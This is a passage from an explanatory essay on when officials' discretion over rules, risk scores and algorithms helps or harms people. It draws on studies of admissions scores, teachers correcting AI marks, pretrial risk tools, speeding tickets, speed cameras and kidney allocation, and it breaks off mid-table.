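Three of the five actions were associated with worse results. The researchers think advisers took these actions when they noticed that a student was in trouble. The notes support that explanation, but harmful advice would produce the same statistical pattern. Recommending a timetable was associated with returning the next term, perhaps only because students who ask about next term's classes already plan to come back.

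The comparison probably also overstated the advisers' advantage. The trial's risk scores were unavailable, so the researchers used a hypothetical algorithm based on little more than what the university had recorded when a student enrolled. An adviser who reacted to a course the student failed last term would therefore seem to have private information, even though early-warning software could easily include that grade. The advantage might be smaller still over a current language model that could talk to students, although Schechtman and colleagues argue that students may need a personal relationship before they will discuss sensitive problems.

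### Would a different algorithm have changed who got in?

Two equally good algorithms can give the same applicant different scores, which seems unfair if the score affects who gets a place. In *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2026) tested whether the score has this effect, using 19,545 applications to a selective US university in 2022. The university had stopped requiring admissions tests, so it gave its officers a score from 1 to 10 to help them decide which files to read first. The score predicted each applicant's chance of admission from past decisions. No score automatically admitted or rejected anyone, and officers also had recommendation letters, which the algorithm did not use.

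The researchers built two models by the same method, training one on the previous year's applications and the other on the previous two years'. The models were about equally accurate but gave different scores to 73% of applicants. For each application, the researchers randomly chose which model's score the officers would see.

Officers saw a single number and did not know which model had produced it. The experiment therefore tested whether an arbitrary difference in scores affected decisions. It did not test how officers would respond if warned that the score was uncertain.

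Lee and colleagues call the effect algorithmic sensitivity and define it as

*AS* = E[*Y*(*H*) − *Y*(*L*)],

where *Y*(*H*) is 1 if the university would admit an applicant after its officers saw the higher of the two scores and 0 if it would not, *Y*(*L*) is the same for the lower score, and E is the average over applicants on whom the models disagreed. The university admitted about 4.4% of these applicants when officers saw the higher score and 4.0% when they saw the lower one. A difference that small could easily be chance. It did not grow consistently as the models disagreed more, and there was no detectable effect among ethnic minority applicants or those whose parents had not been to university.

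The experiment rules out a large effect, but the true difference could plausibly be as much as one percentage point. Applicants would care about a difference of that size, because it would raise a 4% chance of admission by about a quarter.

An applicant who would score 7 under one model and 4 under the other therefore probably lost little, on average, if officers saw the 4. But this depended on how the university used the score. The models disagreed most about applicants in the middle of the scale, so if the university had automatically rejected everyone who scored below 5, the choice of model would have determined the outcome for many of them.

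Stable decisions are not necessarily good ones. The experiment cannot show whether officers considered the score and sensibly discounted small differences, or ignored it. Applicants with higher scores got in more often, but this would have happened even if nobody had looked at the scores, because the models were trained to predict admission. Lee and colleagues nevertheless take it as a sign that the scores mattered to officers. The experiment also could not detect a flaw common to both models, such as a bias learned from the same past decisions.

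Other universities may give AI a larger role. Lee and colleagues mention Virginia Tech, which announced in 2025 that it would pair human essay readers with an AI-supported scoring system. A current language model could also generate an explanation for a score, which officers might find more persuasive than a number alone.

### Do teachers correct an AI's marks?

Unlike admissions decisions, some school exercises have agreed right answers, so researchers can measure whether teachers correct a wrong mark and whether it matters who they think gave it. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) randomly divided 1,339 teachers in Greece into four groups. Each teacher saw one pupil's exercise, a list showing which of its five answers were right, and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10. Some read that a colleague had given the mark, and others that an AI system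 had.

The researchers had in fact chosen the mark themselves, and it was always wrong. In the harsh version, four of the five answers were right, so the exercise deserved 8. In the lenient version only one was right, so it deserved 2. The teachers then gave their own marks. Goulas and colleagues measured the result by what they call the grading fairness gap:

gap = |teacher's mark − correct mark|.

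A teacher who gave 6 to work that deserved 8 would have a gap of 2. Despite its name, the gap measures marking errors and does not compare groups of pupils.

When the proposed mark was too harsh, the average gap was 1.38 points if teachers thought the mark came from a colleague and 1.58 if they thought it came from an AI. After adjustment for differences between the teachers, such as their subject and county, the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the proposed mark was too generous, the label made no detectable difference.

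Teachers were also poor at correcting their colleagues' marks. The harsh mark was three points too low, and the teachers' corrections still left nearly half of that gap on average, even though the list made the right mark easy to work out.

The exercise was the same under both labels, so the extra error must have come from how teachers viewed the source. Goulas and colleagues suggest that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. After marking, teachers rated the grader on qualities such as ability and responsibility. In separate analyses, perceived ability accounted for about 73% of the label's effect and perceived responsibility for about 47%, so the two explanations overlap. General distrust of machines can't explain the extra error, because distrustful teachers would have corrected the AI more.

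This explanation is much less certain than the effect. Teachers gave their ratings after choosing a mark, so they may have been justifying their choice. On average, they also rated the AI as less able than a colleague, even when its mark was harsh, which is hard to reconcile with their deferring to its ability.

In comments at the end of the experiment, many teachers who had doubts about AI grading said it would miss a pupil's circumstances, such as illness or learning difficulties. One asked how to grade a child who would be married off at 12 if held back a year. The exercises contained no information about pupils' circumstances, so the experiment did not test whether teachers grade leniently when they have a reason to.

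Teachers corrected harsh marks less when they thought an AI had given them, so a school that uses AI for first marking could leave more pupils with marks that are too low. If the AI were harsher on one group's work, that group would be harmed most, although the experiment did not examine this. A current model would probably make few mistakes as obvious as those in the experiment, but Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers who miss obvious mistakes are even less likely to catch subtle ones.

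### Which children does anyone test?

A teacher's discretion can matter most before any formal assessment. US schools often run gifted programmes, which offer more advanced work to children who qualify. In most districts a teacher's referral starts the process, and children without one are unlikely to be evaluated, according to The New Republic's *Why Aren't More Black Students Identified as Gifted?* These children are in a similar position to job applicants whom software screens out before a recruiter sees them, except that people do the screening.

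Until 2005, Broward County in Florida selected children for its gifted programme by giving IQ tests to first- and second-graders whom parents or teachers had recommended, according to NBER's *Who Gets into Gifted and Talented Education Programs?* (2015). It then began giving every second-grader a short nonverbal test and sending those with high scores for an IQ test. The standard for entering the programme stayed the same.

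The table shows the share of children in each group whom the district identified as gifted. The economist Susan Dynarski reported these figures in an article quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-read*.

| | Referral by parents and teachers | Test for every child |
|---|---|---|
| Black children | 1% | 3% |
| Hispanic children | 2% | 6% |
| White children | 6% | 8% |

A summary on downes.ca gives smaller increases of 80% for Black children and 130% for Hispanic children. Rounding could explain the difference. For example, a rise from 1.4% to 2.5% is an increase of about 80%, but if the figures are rounded to 1% and 3%, the increase becomes 200%.

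The standard had not changed, so the new test must have found children who would already have qualified if someone had referred them. Card and Giuliano (2016) conclude in *Universal screening increases the representation of low-income and minority students* that parents and teachers had referred too few Black and Hispanic children, children from poor families, English learners, and girls. According to the downes.ca summary, the newly identified children benefited from the programme at least as much as those the old system would have found.

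More white children qualified too, which limited how much the gaps between groups narrowed. Based on rounded figures, the gap between white and Hispanic children fell from four percentage points to two, while the gap between white and Black children stayed at about five.

This is strong evidence against relying on referrals alone, but a teacher may still notice a gifted child who does badly on a short nonverbal test. A district could test everyone and also accept referrals, so that teachers could add children to the pool but not leave anyone out.

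### What if the old rule was the barrier?

Rules can exclude qualified people as well. Most US colleges use a test to decide whether new students can start college-level mathematics and English or must first take remedial courses, which cost money but earn no credit towards a degree. *A Seven-College Experiment Using Algorithms to Track Students* (Bergman, Kopko and Rodriguez, 2021) compared the usual test with an algorithm at seven community colleges in New York State. Both systems were rules with a fixed cut-off, so the experiment did not measure how well a person would have placed the students.

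The algorithm predicted each student's chance of earning at least a C in the college-level course. Besides the test score, it typically used high school grades, the type of diploma and the time since leaving school. Teaching staff at each college chose the cut-off, generally one that would keep pass rates unchanged.

The researchers randomly assigned 12,544 students to one of the two systems. The algorithm raised the share placed in college-level mathematics by 6.6 percentage points and in college-level English by 32 points. The share who passed the course in the first term rose less, by 1.9 points in mathematics and 7 in English, because not everyone took it straight away. Students passed about the same proportion of their college-level credits under both systems.

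More students from nearly every group got into college-level courses. The increase in English was larger for Black students than for white students. In mathematics, women gained more than men, who gained little, and Hispanic students gained less than white students. Remedial credits fell more for students on federal grants for low-income families than for other students.

Bergman and colleagues also tested whether each system underrated some groups. The selective labels problem usually makes this hard, but at one college, almost every student would have qualified for the college-level course under at least one of the two systems. Random assignment therefore gave the researchers results for a sample that covered nearly the whole range of students.

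The table compares students who were equally likely to pass. Each figure shows how far the first group scored below (−) or above (+) the second, in standard deviations. For mathematics, where more results were missing, the figure is the smallest gap consistent with the data.

| | Mathematics test | Mathematics algorithm | English test | English algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white students | −0.37 | −0.05 | −0.28 | +0.05 |
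| Hispanic and white students | −0.27 | 0.00 | −0.19 | +0.10 |
| Women and men | −0.30 | 0.00 | +0.13 | +0.05 |

The mathematics test substantially underrated Black students, Hispanic students and women, while the algorithm nearly eliminated those gaps. In English, the algorithm slightly favoured Hispanic students over equally prepared white students.

Better prediction may not explain all of the improvement in English. Among students who went straight into the college-level course, English test scores explained less than 1% of the variation in who passed. A college might therefore have admitted many more students to the course just by lowering the test's cut-off, with little effect on the pass rate.

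The old test also limited the data the colleges could learn from. Bergman and colleagues found that an English model trained only on students who had passed the test had nearly twice the prediction error of a model trained without that restriction. In mathematics the restriction made almost no difference. The colleges' own algorithms were trained on records with the same limitation, so broader data might have improved their English placements further.

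## What does discretion preserve when it does not improve accuracy?

The colleges' placement algorithm was designed only to predict who would pass a course, but many public decisions have several aims. A judge or caseworker who predicts less accurately than an algorithm may still be worth having if they can, for example, show mercy or answer for the result. There are serious objections to each of these defences of discretion.

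### How front-line officials make policy

Lipsky (1980), in *Street-Level Bureaucracy*, argues that teachers, police officers, welfare workers and lower-court judges in effect make public policy, because an agency's policy is the sum of its staff's individual decisions. A legislature may set a benefit and the conditions for claiming it, but what people receive depends on thousands of these decisions.

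Some situations, such as a police officer stepping into a fight, are too complicated for written instructions. In other areas, there are too many rules to follow. Lipsky describes welfare regulations that were so long and changed so often that staff could reliably apply only the basic ones. He also describes so many laws that police officers could not arrest everyone they saw breaking one. More rules can therefore leave officials with more discretion, because they have to choose which ones to enforce.

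Informal norms fill these gaps, for example by settling which offences to overlook. But colleagues may have adopted a norm only because it saves time. *Toward a Theory of Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1969) traces many routines to shortages of time and information. City judges with tens of thousands of cases a year set bail without knowing the defendant's background. An officer breaking up a bar fight may arrest both people because there is no time to find out who started it.

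### Judging a person or a category

Individual justice is the idea that an official should assess each case on its own merits, without generalising from earlier ones. Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, argues that only human judgement can meaningfully serve it. A statistical score is based on what happened to similar people in the past, and it is the same for everyone with the same recorded facts. Recording more facts makes each group of similar people smaller, but the score still generalises from the group. Suppose one defendant missed a hearing because of a holiday and another because of an emergency operation. A judge can ask why each was absent, while a simple score counts both absences the same.

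But judges generalise too. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) finds that simple decision trees, which sort cases using a few yes-or-no questions in order, can accurately model judges' bail decisions. A judge who considers only the charge and the criminal record is applying an unwritten rule. This doesn't entirely defeat the argument, because a model can predict most decisions correctly and still be wrong about the few in which a judge noticed something unusual.

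Individual justice can also conflict with consistency. If officials never compare cases, two people in the same position may get different results, and neither can use the other's case to show that something went wrong. Binns raises the further problem that officials may apply human judgement unevenly. If they look closely at some files and accept the score for the rest, only some people receive individual justice. Individual justice is therefore a stronger reason to give everyone a chance to explain their circumstances than to let officials override whichever scores they choose.

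A current language model that read the whole file could take the emergency operation into account, which would answer part of the objection to scores. It might still be generalising from its training data, but an experienced judge may also be generalising from past cases.

### Is mercy fair to those who do not receive it?

Mercy goes beyond individual justice by treating people less harshly than they deserve, out of compassion. The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy, in *Forgiveness and Mercy* (Murphy and Hampton, 1988), sees a dilemma for judges. If an offender deserves a lighter sentence, giving one is simply justice, but if not, a judge who gives one neglects the duty to do justice. A creditor can forgive a debt because the money is the creditor's own, but a judge acts for the public.

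Discretion can preserve the public's ability to authorise judges to be merciful. Lipsky writes that society wants its agencies to be impartial and also to show compassion for special circumstances, and a legislature can allow for this by giving judges a range of sentences.

The objection that some people get mercy more easily than others is harder to answer. Lipsky cites research in which police officers tended to be lenient with offenders who seemed sorry and harsh with those who seemed disrespectful, and often tested people to see which they were. Someone who is frightened or speaks little English could easily fail such a test. The same objection applies to traffic officers who let off some speeding drivers and fine others. The Virginia judges' leniency towards young offenders at least depended on age, which anyone could check.

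An agency could turn that kind of leniency into a rule, for instance by removing age from the score. Every young person would then benefit, whether or not they made a good impression. But a rule can't cover reasons for compassion that nobody anticipated.

### Aims that the score omits

Officials may also override a score to pursue an aim it leaves out. *Overriding (In)justice* (Riley, 2024) gives examples from visits to eight jurisdictions and 74 interviews with people who work in or around US pretrial services, mostly pretrial officers or their managers. These officers often interview defendants in jail, calculate the risk score and send the judge a report. In some places, they can depart from the tool's recommendation.

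One officer was reluctant to release homeless people who used heroin every day, for fear that they would die. The score does not include that danger, but jailing people for their own good is not one of the usual legal purposes of bail. Riley also points out that the same concern might lead another officer to recommend release and drug counselling instead.

If the score omits a legitimate aim, the agency can often add it or write a rule for it, so that every officer gives it similar weight. An officer who overrides the score to pursue an illegitimate aim replaces the legislature's values with their own. This defence of discretion is therefore strongest for aims that the agency has openly accepted but can't measure well, such as keeping a family together.

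### Cases that no rule foresaw

Rules and scores also fail when something new happens. *Bureaucracy as a Lens for Analyzing and Designing Algorithmic Systems* (Pääkkönen, Nelimarkka and colleagues, 2020) draws on the sociologist Michel Crozier's study of a French state-owned industrial monopoly. Rules governed nearly everything in its factories except machine breakdowns. Only the maintenance workers could repair the machines, so they gained power over when and how the work was done.

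Pääkkönen and colleagues argue that automation has a similar effect. Developers can retrain an algorithm after it makes mistakes, but the algorithms discussed in the paper cannot reconsider their criteria when an unfamiliar case arrives, so someone has to make the system fit the case. As an organisation automates more, discretion becomes more concentrated in the tasks it can't automate.

Discretion that lets a worker adapt a question that doesn't fit an applicant's life also lets the worker mark an applicant down for being rude. Los Angeles's housing system for homeless people, which Virginia Eubanks studied, ranked applicants by their answers to a standard survey and then matched them with available homes. Workers at different agencies recorded answers differently, partly because of an applicant's attitude and partly because of the workers' own ideas about how the system should work. The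 process looked automatic, but the workers could still influence who got a home.

As one possible remedy, Pääkkönen and colleagues suggest recording who entered each answer, so that an agency can look for systematic differences between workers. A current language model could do some of the adapting, but the agency would still need someone with the authority to decide that its usual rule should not apply.

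### Someone to answer for the decision

People may also want an identifiable person to give reasons and take responsibility. Huq (2020), in *A Right to a Human Decision*, describes a growing legal response to automation, a right to have a person make the decision. European data protection law has embraced the idea and US law is moving towards it, especially in criminal justice, but Huq finds that no jurisdiction has defined the right precisely. Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* argues that the European rule reflects a misconception about how human judgement and automated systems work together.

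The person blamed for an automated system's failure may not be the one responsible for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) compares the operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the passengers. When such a system fails, Elish argues, the nearest person often takes the blame despite having had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. The autopilot disconnected, and the pilots had to handle an emergency that long reliance on automation had left them poorly prepared for.

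Riley found that some prosecutors had held pretrial officers personally responsible for an automated tool's recommendations, especially in cases of domestic violence or sexual offences against children. One agency responded by printing a disclaimer on every report, saying that the recommendation was automatic and did not reflect anyone's professional opinion.

Fear of blame can also change the decision. One officer said they would recommend against bail for anyone charged with rape, whatever the tool recommended, so that a judge who released the person would be responsible for anything that followed. Because only mistaken releases come to light, this kind of accountability makes officials more reluctant to release people but does not necessarily make them consider each case more carefully.

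### A norm that cameras can measure

In most of these settings, nobody can measure exactly how far an informal norm moves decisions away from the written rule. Baseball is an exception because cameras record the path of every pitch. If the batter does not swing, an umpire decides whether the ball passed through the strike zone, an area over home plate between the batter's knees and midsection. The umpire calls a strike if it did and a ball if it did not. Three strikes put the batter out, and four balls let the batter walk to first base.

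Umpires change the size of the strike zone with the count of balls and strikes, although the rule book does not. According to Baseball Prospectus, the zone they enforce at no balls and two strikes is only about two-thirds the size of the zone at three balls and no strikes. Researchers measure the zone by drawing a line through the places where umpires call half of the pitches strikes. The Hardball Times' *The Compassionate Umpire* used this method to calculate an overall area of 3.09 square feet.

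The shift also appears at the corners of the zone. Over five seasons, umpires called about 22% of pitches there strikes, but only 13% when the batter already had two strikes, according to FanGraphs' *How the Strike Zone Alters by Count*.

A common explanation is that umpires do not want to settle the contest between pitcher and batter themselves, so they give the benefit of the doubt to whoever is about to lose. That would be an informal norm much like a judge's leniency. Umpires may also be trying to be accurate. Pitchers who are ahead often aim outside the zone on purpose, so an umpire who is unsure about a close pitch may guess from the count that it was a ball. Either motive could produce a smaller zone, so a smaller zone alone does not show which explanation is right.

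A tracking system that called every pitch by location would remove the shift, whatever its cause. Major League Baseball tested full automation in the minor leagues but chose a compromise for 2026. Umpires still call every pitch, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately challenge a call, and the tracking system then decides it. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the original call was right. Commissioner Rob Manfred said a key reason for the compromise was that players strongly preferred challenges to full automation.

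The compromise lets players appeal the umpires' leniency. If a pitch clips the corner and the umpire calls it a ball to spare a batter with two strikes, the catcher can challenge and get the batter out. This leniency survives only when the players it disadvantages don't notice it, have no challenges left, or think the call isn't worth contesting. FanGraphs' *The Strike Zone Is Shrinking. Here's How* (2026) reports that the zone umpires call has been getting smaller. Umpires may be adapting to a machine that can correct them in public, though there could be other reasons.

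### Do people value human involvement for its own sake?

The players' preference might be specific to their sport. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2022), in *Fair Governance with Humans and Machines*, tested a similar preference among the public. They asked 1,598 people in the United States to read about three government decisions: whether to search everyone in a small area for weapons, which pupils to admit to a school, and where to settle refugees.

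The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four arrangements for all three decisions. In one, an official decided without an algorithm. In another, an algorithm decided and nobody could overrule it. In the other two, an official could overrule the algorithm, and analysed every case separately in one arrangement but only some cases in the other. Participants rated each procedure from 1 (very unfair) to 7 (very fair) without knowing its results. The table gives the average ratings.

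| | Police searches | School admissions | Refugee placement | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human alone | 4.51 | 5.15 | 5.00 | 4.89 |
| Algorithm, official always analyses the case | 5.02 | 5.29 | 5.29 | 5.20 |
| Algorithm, official sometimes analyses the case | 4.74 | 4.86 | 4.94 | 4.84 |
| Algorithm alone | 4.50 | 4.70 | 4.71 | 4.64 |

Participants also rated how accurate they thought each procedure was. They expected an official who always checked the algorithm to be the most accurate, which partly explains why they considered that procedure the fairest. But they expected the human alone and the algorithm alone to be about equally accurate, and still rated the algorithm alone less fair. Adjusting for expected accuracy hardly changed that difference. This is good evidence that people object to full automation for reasons other than mistakes, although the experiment doesn't identify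 those reasons.

The objection is fairly mild. The algorithm alone scored a quarter of a point below the human alone, and every arrangement scored above the middle of the scale. For police searches, participants rated the two as equally fair. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach suggest that distrust of the police after cases such as the murder of George Floyd may explain this. They also cite a survey by Marcinkowski and colleagues (2020) in which students considered an algorithm fairer than a university admissions committee.

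Participants were paid online workers judging imaginary cases, and 63% were men. People who had just lost a school place might feel differently, and so might people who now use language models every day.

Overall, participants rated an official who usually relied on the algorithm about as highly as one who worked without it. An agency could therefore win public acceptance with a reviewer who rarely looks at a case, even if that reviewer provides little individual justice or mercy.

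### How officials work around a score

Officials often value their discretion enough to protect it from a score. Angèle Christin's study of US criminal courts, which Pääkkönen and colleagues discuss, found judges who ignored risk scores, manipulated them or openly criticised them. These judges regarded their judgement as an essential part of justice. Earlier research that Riley cites describes police officers who interfered with their patrol cars' antennae so managers could not listen to them.

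Pretrial officers in Virginia can formally override the tool's recommendation if they write down a reason, but under state guidelines they should do so in no more than 15% of cases. Riley found that some avoided the limit by describing aggravating or mitigating circumstances in the report without recording an override.

Others changed the inputs to the score. One officer described revisiting borderline cases and altering the entries for employment or drug history to see whether the recommendation changed, then keeping the new entries if they seemed legitimate. The definitions were loose enough to allow this. One officer counted 20 hours of any regular work a week as employment, while a colleague in the same office required 30 hours and excluded odd jobs.

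Central control reduced this variation but didn't eliminate it. Kentucky calculates scores in state-run call centres, using a tool that needs no interview. But its pretrial officers write reports on defendants' finances and past conduct, and can emphasise facts that favour release or detention. Elsewhere, the head of pretrial services took cakes to judges' meetings and arranged for staff to add their own written accounts to the case documents.

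Riley classifies overrides by whether an official procedure covers them, whether they leave a record, who can see them, and whether they break an explicit rule. A formal override in Virginia leaves a written reason that the court can read. When an officer changes an answer after an interview in jail, the file shows only the resulting score and the officer's agreement with it.

An auditor would count that case as agreement. Override rates may therefore understate how often staff depart from a tool. Developers who later use the altered records to improve the tool will unknowingly learn from the officers' changes.

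### Telling a norm from a habit

An office can test an unwritten standard by asking whether its staff can state it, defend it in public and apply it to everyone. For example, "We recommend release for people who are the only carer of a small child, unless the charge involves violence" is clear enough to discuss, but colleagues have no way to check a standard like "I can tell when someone is sorry".

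Experienced officials may object that they know more than they can put into a rule. Bernardo Zacka's book on front-line officials offers a partial answer. As LSE Review of Books' *Book Review* (2018) explains, Zacka thinks caseworkers reason well by comparing a new case with familiar ones and noting the differences that matter morally. They can also state a norm by naming a few clear cases and explaining why a new one resembles them. Colleagues can then challenge the comparison, which works best in an office where people have different moral outlooks. Kirk Center's *When the State Meets the Street* reports Zacka's warning that, without some restraint, officials may sort people into the deserving and the undeserving.

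A standard can be clear and evenly applied but still be hard to justify to the people it affects. One officer in Riley's study never recommended bail for people charged with sexual offences against children, because of how it would look. That rule is easy to state and apply, but protecting the agency's reputation is a poor reason to give a defendant who would return to court and harm nobody. Binns (2018), in *Algorithmic accountability and public reason*, argues that organisations which use algorithms owe the people affected a justification, and draws on the democratic ideal of public reason to define what counts as one. Public reason roughly means reasons that citizens with different values could all accept. The same requirement can apply to officials who depart from an algorithm.

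Umpires' calls show why it matters to examine each pattern separately. The strike zone they call changes with the count, and a league could openly defend that as letting the players decide the contest, though it would do better to put that in the rule book. But the zone also differs considerably between right- and left-handed batters, according to FanGraphs' *The Size of the Strike Zone by Count*. Nobody could defend that difference as mercy, and umpires may not have known about it until someone measured their calls.

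Recorded reasons can help reveal such patterns in an agency if they cover changes to inputs as well as formal overrides. Even then, the records may leave out people who never had a chance to benefit from discretion. If officers are lenient towards sole carers but ask only some defendants whether they have children, every recorded act of leniency may be justified while other sole carers stay in jail.

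## Who benefits when staff may depart from a rule or ranking?

Sole carers whom nobody asks about their children miss out on exceptions that others like them receive. The same problem can arise wherever staff may make exceptions to a rule that sets what people owe or a ranking that sets who comes next. Speeding fines and kidney transplants offer unusually clear evidence. The fines follow a fixed scale, and a formula ranks the kidney patients. Neither depends on AI, but both are precise enough for researchers to see when staff depart from them.

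### Why do so many tickets say 9 miles per hour?

In Florida, a ticket for driving 10 miles per hour over the limit costs about $75 more than a ticket for 9 over. Officers usually know how fast a driver was going, but they can write a lower speed on the ticket. More than 30% of the Florida Highway Patrol's speeding tickets are for exactly 9 over and less than 1% are for 8 or 10, according to EconoFact's *What Drives Racial Differences in Speeding Tickets?* (2021). Economists call this kind of cluster just below a threshold "bunching".

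Some officers write down a lower speed as a favour, so tickets bunch just under the threshold, at 9 mph over the limit. *A Few Bad Apples?* (Goncalves and Mello, 2018) examined 1.1 million tickets from 1,591 officers and found that about a third of the officers almost never wrote one for 9 mph over. If drivers caused the bunching by keeping just under the threshold, it would appear in every officer's tickets.

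White drivers receive this favour more often. EconoFact reports that 34% of their tickets are for 9 over, compared with 25% of tickets to Black and Hispanic drivers. White drivers might simply have been going more slowly, and the records contain only the speed the officer wrote down. But the strict officers write down what they saw, so their tickets show how fast each group was really driving. Goncalves and Mello therefore estimated the difference in leniency as

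(*W*₁ − *W*₀) − (*M*₁ − *M*₀),

where *W*₁ is the share of white drivers' tickets that lenient officers write for exactly 9 over, *W*₀ is the same share for strict officers, and *M*₁ and *M*₀ are the shares for Black and Hispanic drivers. Among drivers stopped in the same county at similar times, the difference was about six percentage points. Lenient officers wrote about 45% of their tickets for 9 over, so this is a substantial gap. Faster driving explained only 17% of the gap within a county.

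In the published version, Goncalves and Mello (2021) estimate that 42% of officers discriminated. Dismissing the most biased 5% would barely narrow the statewide gap, because so many others contribute to it.

In the researchers' simulations, moving officers between counties almost closed the gap. The strictest officers tend to work in counties with many Black and Hispanic drivers. An officer who never reduces anyone's charged speed treats every driver alike, but still adds to the statewide gap by working in one of those counties. Similarly, evenhanded judges in different Kentucky courtrooms could together produce a racial gap. Reassignment would give each group a similar chance of meeting a lenient officer, but it would not make the biased officers less biased.

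Ticket data also leave out the drivers whom officers ignored or let off with a warning. *High-frequency location data show that race affects citations and fines for speeding* (2025) avoids this problem by using location data from 222,838 Lyft drivers in Florida. At the same speed, drivers from racial and ethnic minorities were 24% to 33% more likely than white drivers to get a speeding ticket. The gap in reduced speeds is therefore probably only part of the difference in leniency.

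### Does the leniency make roads safer?

Officers might defend their discretion by saying they save the full fine for drivers who need it. Goncalves and Mello (2025), in *Police Discretion and Public Safety*, tested this by comparing drivers who happened to meet stricter or more lenient officers on similar patrols. Raising the fine by about $125 reduced the chance of another traffic offence in the following year by 1.6 percentage points. It also seemed to reduce crashes slightly, though that result is less certain.

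Officers tended to give full fines to the drivers most likely to reoffend. If given a discount, these drivers would have reoffended about 15% more often than the drivers who did get one. But a full fine changed their behaviour least. The officers were responding to risk rather than benefit, like a child protection agency that investigates the families at highest risk instead of those it can help most. Goncalves and Mello estimate that ending the discounts would cut reoffending by 2.2%. About half of this reduction is what the same number of extra full fines would achieve among average drivers. The rest arises because the drivers who now get discounts respond more strongly than average to a full fine.

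People may still think it fair to be harder on habitual offenders, and the researchers do not rule that out. But they doubt that compassion is the main reason officers give discounts. Drivers are about 40% more likely to contest the higher fine, and when they do, the officer is expected in court, so recording a lower speed can save the officer a morning.

### Are speed cameras fairer?

Unlike a police officer, a speed camera has no discretion over whom to ticket. *The racial composition of road users, traffic citations, and police stops* (Xu, Smart and colleagues, 2024) compared camera tickets and police stops in Chicago with the racial mix of drivers on each road, estimated from mobile phone data. On a road where half the drivers were Black, Black drivers would account for about 70% of police stops but 54% of camera tickets, according to NBC Chicago.

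This is good evidence that the racial mix of drivers ticketed by cameras was closer to the mix on the road than that of drivers stopped by police, but the comparison is not exact. The police also stopped drivers for offences other than speeding, and the researchers had to infer the race of ticketed drivers from the neighbourhood where the city mailed each ticket, according to University of Illinois Chicago's *Black drivers stopped by police more than ticketed by speed cameras*.

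The tickets still fell unevenly across the city. The news organisation ProPublica found that 38% of speed camera tickets went to majority-Black postal areas, which had 27% of the population, although cameras were not concentrated there. The journalists mostly blamed wide, highway-like roads that encourage speeding, according to Streetsblog USA's *When Speed Cameras Are Racist* (2022). Sutton and Tilahun (2022), in *Red-Light and Speed Cameras*, similarly found no detectable difference between majority-Black and majority-white areas in the rate at which cameras ticketed passing vehicles, but households in majority-Black areas received more tickets. Residents of those areas may drive more or have to pass more cameras, but the researchers had no direct data on their journeys.

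The city's choice of sites and hours can also affect where tickets are issued. Chicago's cameras near parks run from 6 a.m. to 11 p.m. every day, while those near schools run for 12 hours on school days only. School cameras made up 46% of the speed cameras in the study but issued only 18% of the tickets. They were about a third of the cameras elsewhere but 71% in majority-Hispanic areas, which may be why cameras there issued fewer tickets.

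Police patrols can also be unevenly placed. *Measuring racial and ethnic disparities in traffic enforcement with large-scale telematics data* compared speeding stops with actual driving in ten US cities. Relative to how people drove, police made more stops in neighbourhoods with more non-white residents in Mesa, Arizona, but fewer in Houston.

Counting only tickets also ignores the people a camera protects. *Can speed cameras make streets safer?* (2025) studied the introduction of 2,000 cameras in New York City and found that collisions fell by 30% and injuries by 16% over the next seven months. A neighbourhood with dangerous roads may therefore get both more fines and fewer injuries. *Balancing Safety and Equity in Traffic Enforcement* (Bernal, Horiike and Mills, 2025) found that the choice of sites in Oakland, California, followed crashes more closely than it followed race, income or age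 alone.

Camera enforcement can still be lenient. During the years that Sutton and Tilahun studied, Chicago sent first-time speeders a warning instead of a fine. It also ignored speeds up to 9 mph over the limit, although official fines started at 6 mph over. These allowances applied to every driver. People still reviewed the images, as state law requires, and in 2019 they confirmed a violation in only 28% of the cases that speed cameras flagged.

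### How does a kidney skip the waiting list?

About 90,000 people in the United States are waiting for a kidney from a deceased donor. When one becomes available, a computer ranks the compatible patients, mainly by how long they have waited. The ranking also depends on distance and gives priority to children and to patients whose immune systems would reject most kidneys. A procurement organisation, which recovers organs from donors in its region, then offers the kidney to each patient's transplant centre in ranked order. Surgeons there accept or decline on the patient's behalf.

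Each refusal of a kidney takes time, and the organ deteriorates once it is out of the body. New information also arrives after the computer has made its list. *Out of Sequence Offers* (Ashlagi and Roth, 2026) cites research in which surgeons left 28% of all kidneys unused, compared with 88% of those that five centres had each turned down for several patients at once before the organ was recovered. A procurement organisation that sees such refusals may skip down the list to a centre that often accepts difficult kidneys. It commonly makes an open offer, which lets the centre give the kidney to any of its suitable patients.

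If nobody higher on the list would have accepted the kidney in time, those patients lose nothing by being skipped, and a kidney that might have been wasted gets used. But if one of them would have accepted it, skipping only moves the kidney from one patient to another. The case for each exception therefore depends on predicting whether any of them would have accepted the kidney in time, and nobody tests that prediction once it has gone to someone else.

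Transplants that skipped patients on the waiting list rose from 2% of deceased-donor kidney transplants in 2020 to 16% in 2023, according to Hooper Lundy's *New Study Finds Disparities in Out-of-sequence Distribution of Donated Kidneys* (2025). Using a somewhat broader count, Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026), in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*, put the share at 22.6% in 2024, or 4,595 kidneys. They link the rise to a 2021 change in the allocation rules that made placing kidneys more complicated, and to new federal performance measures for procurement organisations, based partly on how many of their organs are transplanted.

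### Who gets a kidney out of turn?

Yu and colleagues found 4,313 donors with one kidney placed in order and the other out of order. Two kidneys from the same donor are usually of similar quality, so this design removes most differences between organs. The table compares the people who received the in-order kidneys with those who received the out-of-order ones.

| | Kidney placed in order | Kidney placed out of order |
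|---|---|---|
| Median position on the list | 9 | 462 |
| Transplant before needing dialysis | 10.2% | 17.1% |
| Median years on dialysis, for those who had it | 4.7 | 2.7 |
| Private insurance | 23.0% | 29.1% |
| College degree | 25.5% | 29.9% |
| Women | 43.1% | 33.9% |
| Black | 40.3% | 32.4% |

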